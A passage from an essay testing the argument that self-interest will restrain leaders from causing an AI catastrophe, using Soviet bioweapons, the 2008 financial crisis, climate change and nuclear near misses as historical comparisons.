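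Soviet leaders understood the danger, since it was the reason for having the weapons. A smallpox epidemic could have spread back to their own country, but they could hope to vaccinate themselves, and they did not live downwind of the laboratory. The treaty also had no inspections. Ken Alibek, a senior scientist in the programme who later moved to the United States, wrote that he had believed the Americans were cheating too.

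That belief was false, and inspections might have corrected it. Fudenberg and Koh's models predict this kind of failure when rivals can't see each other stop. But the Soviet leaders might have cheated anyway, since an advantage is worth more when the enemy has given it up.

### The financial crisis of 2008

Bankers in the 2000s had an obvious selfish reason to avoid a crash, but they caused one anyway. Lenders gave mortgages to people unlikely to repay them. Banks bundled the loans into securities and sold them to investors, and credit-rating agencies rated many of these securities very safe. American house prices doubled between 2000 and 2006, then fell by about a third. The investment bank Bear Stearns had to sell itself for very little in March 2008, and Lehman Brothers went bankrupt in September, which set off a worldwide panic.

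This is the closest test of the self-interest argument because influential people had relied on a version of it. Alan Greenspan, who ran the US Federal Reserve for 18 years, had opposed stricter regulation partly because he thought lenders would protect themselves. In his experience, a bank's loan officers knew far more about their borrowers than the best regulators did.

On 23 October 2008, Alan Greenspan testified before a committee of the House of Representatives. According to the transcript published by the U.S. Congress, he said that people who had counted on lenders' self-interest to protect their shareholders, "myself especially, are in a state of shocked disbelief". Henry Waxman, the chairman, asked where he had gone wrong. Greenspan said he had been wrong to presume that self-interest made banks and other organisations best able to protect their own shareholders. He said he had found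 "a flaw" in his model of how the world works, after 40 years or more of considerable evidence that it worked exceptionally well.

He said he had been only partially wrong about regulation, and he still thought most financial derivatives were working well. He also said he did not fully understand why the failure had happened.

His prepared statement did suggest two reasons. Many firms thought they could sell mortgage securities so quickly that they never put their own shareholders' money at risk, so they had no incentive to check the loans. And the banks' risk models mostly used data from the previous two decades, which had been good ones. On this account, self-interest didn't restrain the bankers because they believed the harm would fall on somebody else and could not see how large it was.

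Edward Gramlich, a governor of the Federal Reserve, warned Greenspan in 2000 about predatory lending, but Greenspan doubted that Gramlich's proposed remedy would work. John Snow, a former Treasury secretary, told the committee that in 2005 he had called in all the main mortgage regulators to ask whether dangerous risks were building up. Each regulator knew about only one part of the market.

Greenspan wanted firms that issue such securities to keep a meaningful part of them, to make self-interest work better. Such a rule would be unnecessary for human extinction, because everyone's own life is already at risk. But it isn't clear that bearing more of the losses would have made the bankers more careful.

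### Bank bosses with the most to lose

*Bank CEO Incentives and the Credit Crisis* (Fahlenbrach and Stulz, 2010) examined whether 95 American banks did better in the crisis when their chief executives had more of their own wealth at stake. At the end of 2006, the median chief executive held shares and options worth $35.6 million, about eight times a year's pay. If self-interest makes people careful, the banks whose chief executives had the largest stakes should have lost the least.

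Banks whose chief executives owned larger stakes in them did worse. A stake one standard deviation larger, or nearly five times the size, was associated with a return to shareholders that was 9.6 percentage points lower between July 2007 and December 2008. The bank's return on equity, a measure of profit, was 10.5 points lower.

The chief executives also lost an average of $31.5 million on their shares, though a few very large losses raised that average and the median was only $5.1 million. More than three-quarters of them reported no sales of shares they already held, and Fahlenbrach and Stulz found no record of anyone using the usual financial contracts to insure their shares against a fall. People who saw a crash coming would surely have sold. Fahlenbrach and Stulz think it plausible that the executives took risks they believed were good for their shareholders and for themselves.

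The finding doesn't prove that a large stake makes people reckless, because optimistic bosses may both keep more shares and take more risks. The result also depends on how the stake is measured, since the percentage of a bank that its chief executive owned had no clear relation to how the bank's shares performed. But no version of the analysis gave evidence that a larger stake helped.

Cheng, Raina and Xiong (2014), in *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble*, found similar blindness among mid-level managers who traded or issued mortgage securities. During the boom, these managers bought second homes and moved into more expensive ones, when anyone who knew a crash was coming should have sold or at least avoided buying. Their own housing investments did significantly worse than those of lawyers and of financial analysts who worked on other industries. Cheng and colleagues could not see everything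 the managers owned, so some may have protected themselves in other ways.

### The money they had already taken out

*The Wages of Failure* (Bebchuk, Cohen and Spamann, 2010) disputes the idea that the bankers' losses prove their incentives were sound. When Bear Stearns and Lehman collapsed, newspapers reported that their bosses had been ruined along with their shareholders. Each chief executive had indeed lost over $900 million compared with the peak value of his shares, but the paper also counts what the top five executives at each firm had taken out since 2000.

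| Top five executives, 2000–2008 (in 2009 dollars) | Bear Stearns | Lehman Brothers |
|---|---|---|
| Cash bonuses | $327 million | $164 million |
| Cash from selling shares and options | $1,106 million | $850 million |
| Value left after the collapse | $29 million | $0 |
| Total | $1,462 million | $1,014 million |
| Value of their holdings at the start | $798 million | $601 million |
| Net gain | $664 million | $413 million |

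Shareholders who kept their shares throughout those years lost most of their money, while the executives made large net gains. No executive had to return a bonus when the profits it was based on turned into losses.

Suppose a risky strategy earns a bank executive an extra $40 million in cash every year, but has a 10% chance each year of wiping out the executive's $300 million in shares. The expected loss is $30 million a year, so a selfish executive who fully understood the danger should still take the risk. If the bank collapsed at the end of the ninth year, the executive would lose $300 million but would already have collected $360 million.

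Bebchuk and colleagues agree that the executives would have been much richer if their firms had survived, and that they did not foresee the collapse, since they would otherwise have sold everything. The figures show that the executives had an incentive to take excessive risks, but not that the incentive changed what they did. The study also covers only ten people at two failed firms. Bhagat and Bolton (2011) call the view that pay led bankers to take excessive risks the "Managerial Incentives Hypothesis" and contrast it with Fahlenbrach and Stulz's conclusion.

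The two studies conflict less than they seem to. One measures losses from the end of 2006 and the other measures gains from 2000, so the same person can be a loser in the first and a winner in the second. An executive could also have both misjudged the danger and had a reason not to look at it too closely.

Neither explanation supports the self-interest argument. If Fahlenbrach and Stulz are right, people with a fortune at stake failed to recognise the danger, so premise 4 fails. If pay was the main cause, leaders did not really share the harm, so premise 2 fails. Competition made things worse. Fahlenbrach and Stulz mention that chief executives may have feared losing their jobs if their banks did not grow quickly. Charles Prince, then head of Citigroup, said in July 2007 that as long as the music was playing, you had to get up and dance.

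The comparison with AI is imperfect. Any unspent money that an executive took out early would be useless after extinction, so Bebchuk and colleagues' objection mostly applies to catastrophes that the powerful survive. People may also think harder about a threat to their lives than about a threat to their shares. On the other hand, the bankers had centuries of financial crises to learn from, and governments rescued the system with hundreds of billions of dollars. Nobody could carry out a similar rescue after losing control of a superintelligence.

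Christopher Cox, who headed the agency that oversaw the investment banks, told the same hearing that voluntary regulation of large financial groups does not work. The accord that six AI companies signed in September 2026 is voluntary too.

### Climate change

Leaders have known about climate change for decades, but most of the harm comes later and falls on other people. A president in their sixties will not see the end of the century, and a rich country can afford sea walls and air conditioning. Nearly every large economy has to cut emissions, and each pays for its own cuts while the whole world benefits. The students who played for €40 in the climate experiments described earlier at least stood to lose their own money at the end of the game.

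Self-interest therefore predicts slow progress, and progress has been slow. The world's governments agreed to tackle climate change in 1992, and annual carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels are now more than 50% higher than they were then. The most encouraging change, which resembles DuPont's, is that solar panels and batteries have become so cheap that many people buy them to save money, whether or not they care about the climate.

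Climate change is weak evidence against the self-interest argument, because it mostly harms people other than the powerful, and the argument applies only to harms the powerful would suffer themselves. Climate change is better evidence about catastrophes that would spare the powerful, such as mass poverty after automation.

### Hindsight and survival

Even if each of the four questions had only a yes or no answer, there would be 16 possible combinations, so five cases can't show which answer made the difference. The record also depends on which cases are included. It would look worse with leaded petrol and asbestos, which companies kept selling for decades after the first warnings, and better with the pause that biologists agreed to in 1974, before they knew whether it was safe to combine genes from different species.

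Hindsight also makes the outcomes look more certain than they were. If Arkhipov had been on a different submarine, nuclear weapons might now be the standard example of self-interest failing, even though the answers to the four questions would be the same.

Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, but that could be luck. If the chance of someone using one had been 1% every year, there would still have been a 44% chance of reaching 2026 without it happening. At 5% a year, the chance would have been under 2%. The record is therefore good evidence that the yearly risk was well below 5%, but it is also consistent with a risk of 1%, which would mean a 63% chance of nuclear use over a century.

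Extinction raises a further problem because it would leave nobody to study it, whereas most nuclear wars would probably have left some survivors. Anyone looking back will find that humanity has survived every danger so far, whether past leaders were wise or merely lucky. Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom named this effect the anthropic shadow in 2010.

People disagree about how strongly humanity's survival since 1945 suggests that the risk of extinction is low. Suppose someone in 1945 thought the yearly risk was equally likely to be 0.1% or 2%. Humanity's chance of surviving the next 81 years would be 92% at the lower risk and 19% at the higher one. If survival counts as ordinary evidence, that person should now be about 83% confident in the lower figure. If it doesn't count, because nobody could have observed anything else, their confidence should still be 50%.

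There is a good argument for the first answer. A prisoner who survives a firing squad has reason to suspect that the soldiers missed on purpose, even though he couldn't have wondered about it if he had died. But people who accept the second answer can't learn anything about extinction merely from the fact that it hasn't happened.

Near misses are more useful evidence, since people survive to record them. Many close calls would suggest that a record of avoiding disaster owes a lot to luck, although something also stopped the disaster each time. The nuclear incidents of 1962 and 1983 fit both interpretations, and governments have probably kept others secret.

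With those cautions, restraint seems to have worked best where it required little sacrifice and few parties had to agree. The risk of being harmed themselves helped restrain leaders in the nuclear case, but DuPont didn't need that risk to show restraint, and it wasn't enough to restrain the banks.

| Case | Did leaders share the harm? | Could they see it? | Who had to cooperate? | What did restraint cost? | Result |
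|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone layer | Slightly | Clearly only after 1985 | A few large producers and their governments | Little, and DuPont expected to gain | Success, after a long delay |
| Nuclear war | Yes | Yes | Two states by 1949, now nine | Usually little, but more in a crisis | No use in war since 1945, with near misses |
| Biological weapons | Partly | Yes | Every state able to make them | Little for the United States | American restraint, Soviet cheating |
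| Financial crisis | Partly, after years of large gains | Most did not | Many banks and regulators | Profits, bonuses and perhaps jobs | Failure |
| Climate change | Partly, and later than others | Yes | Nearly every large economy | A lot, though less each year | Slow and partial progress |
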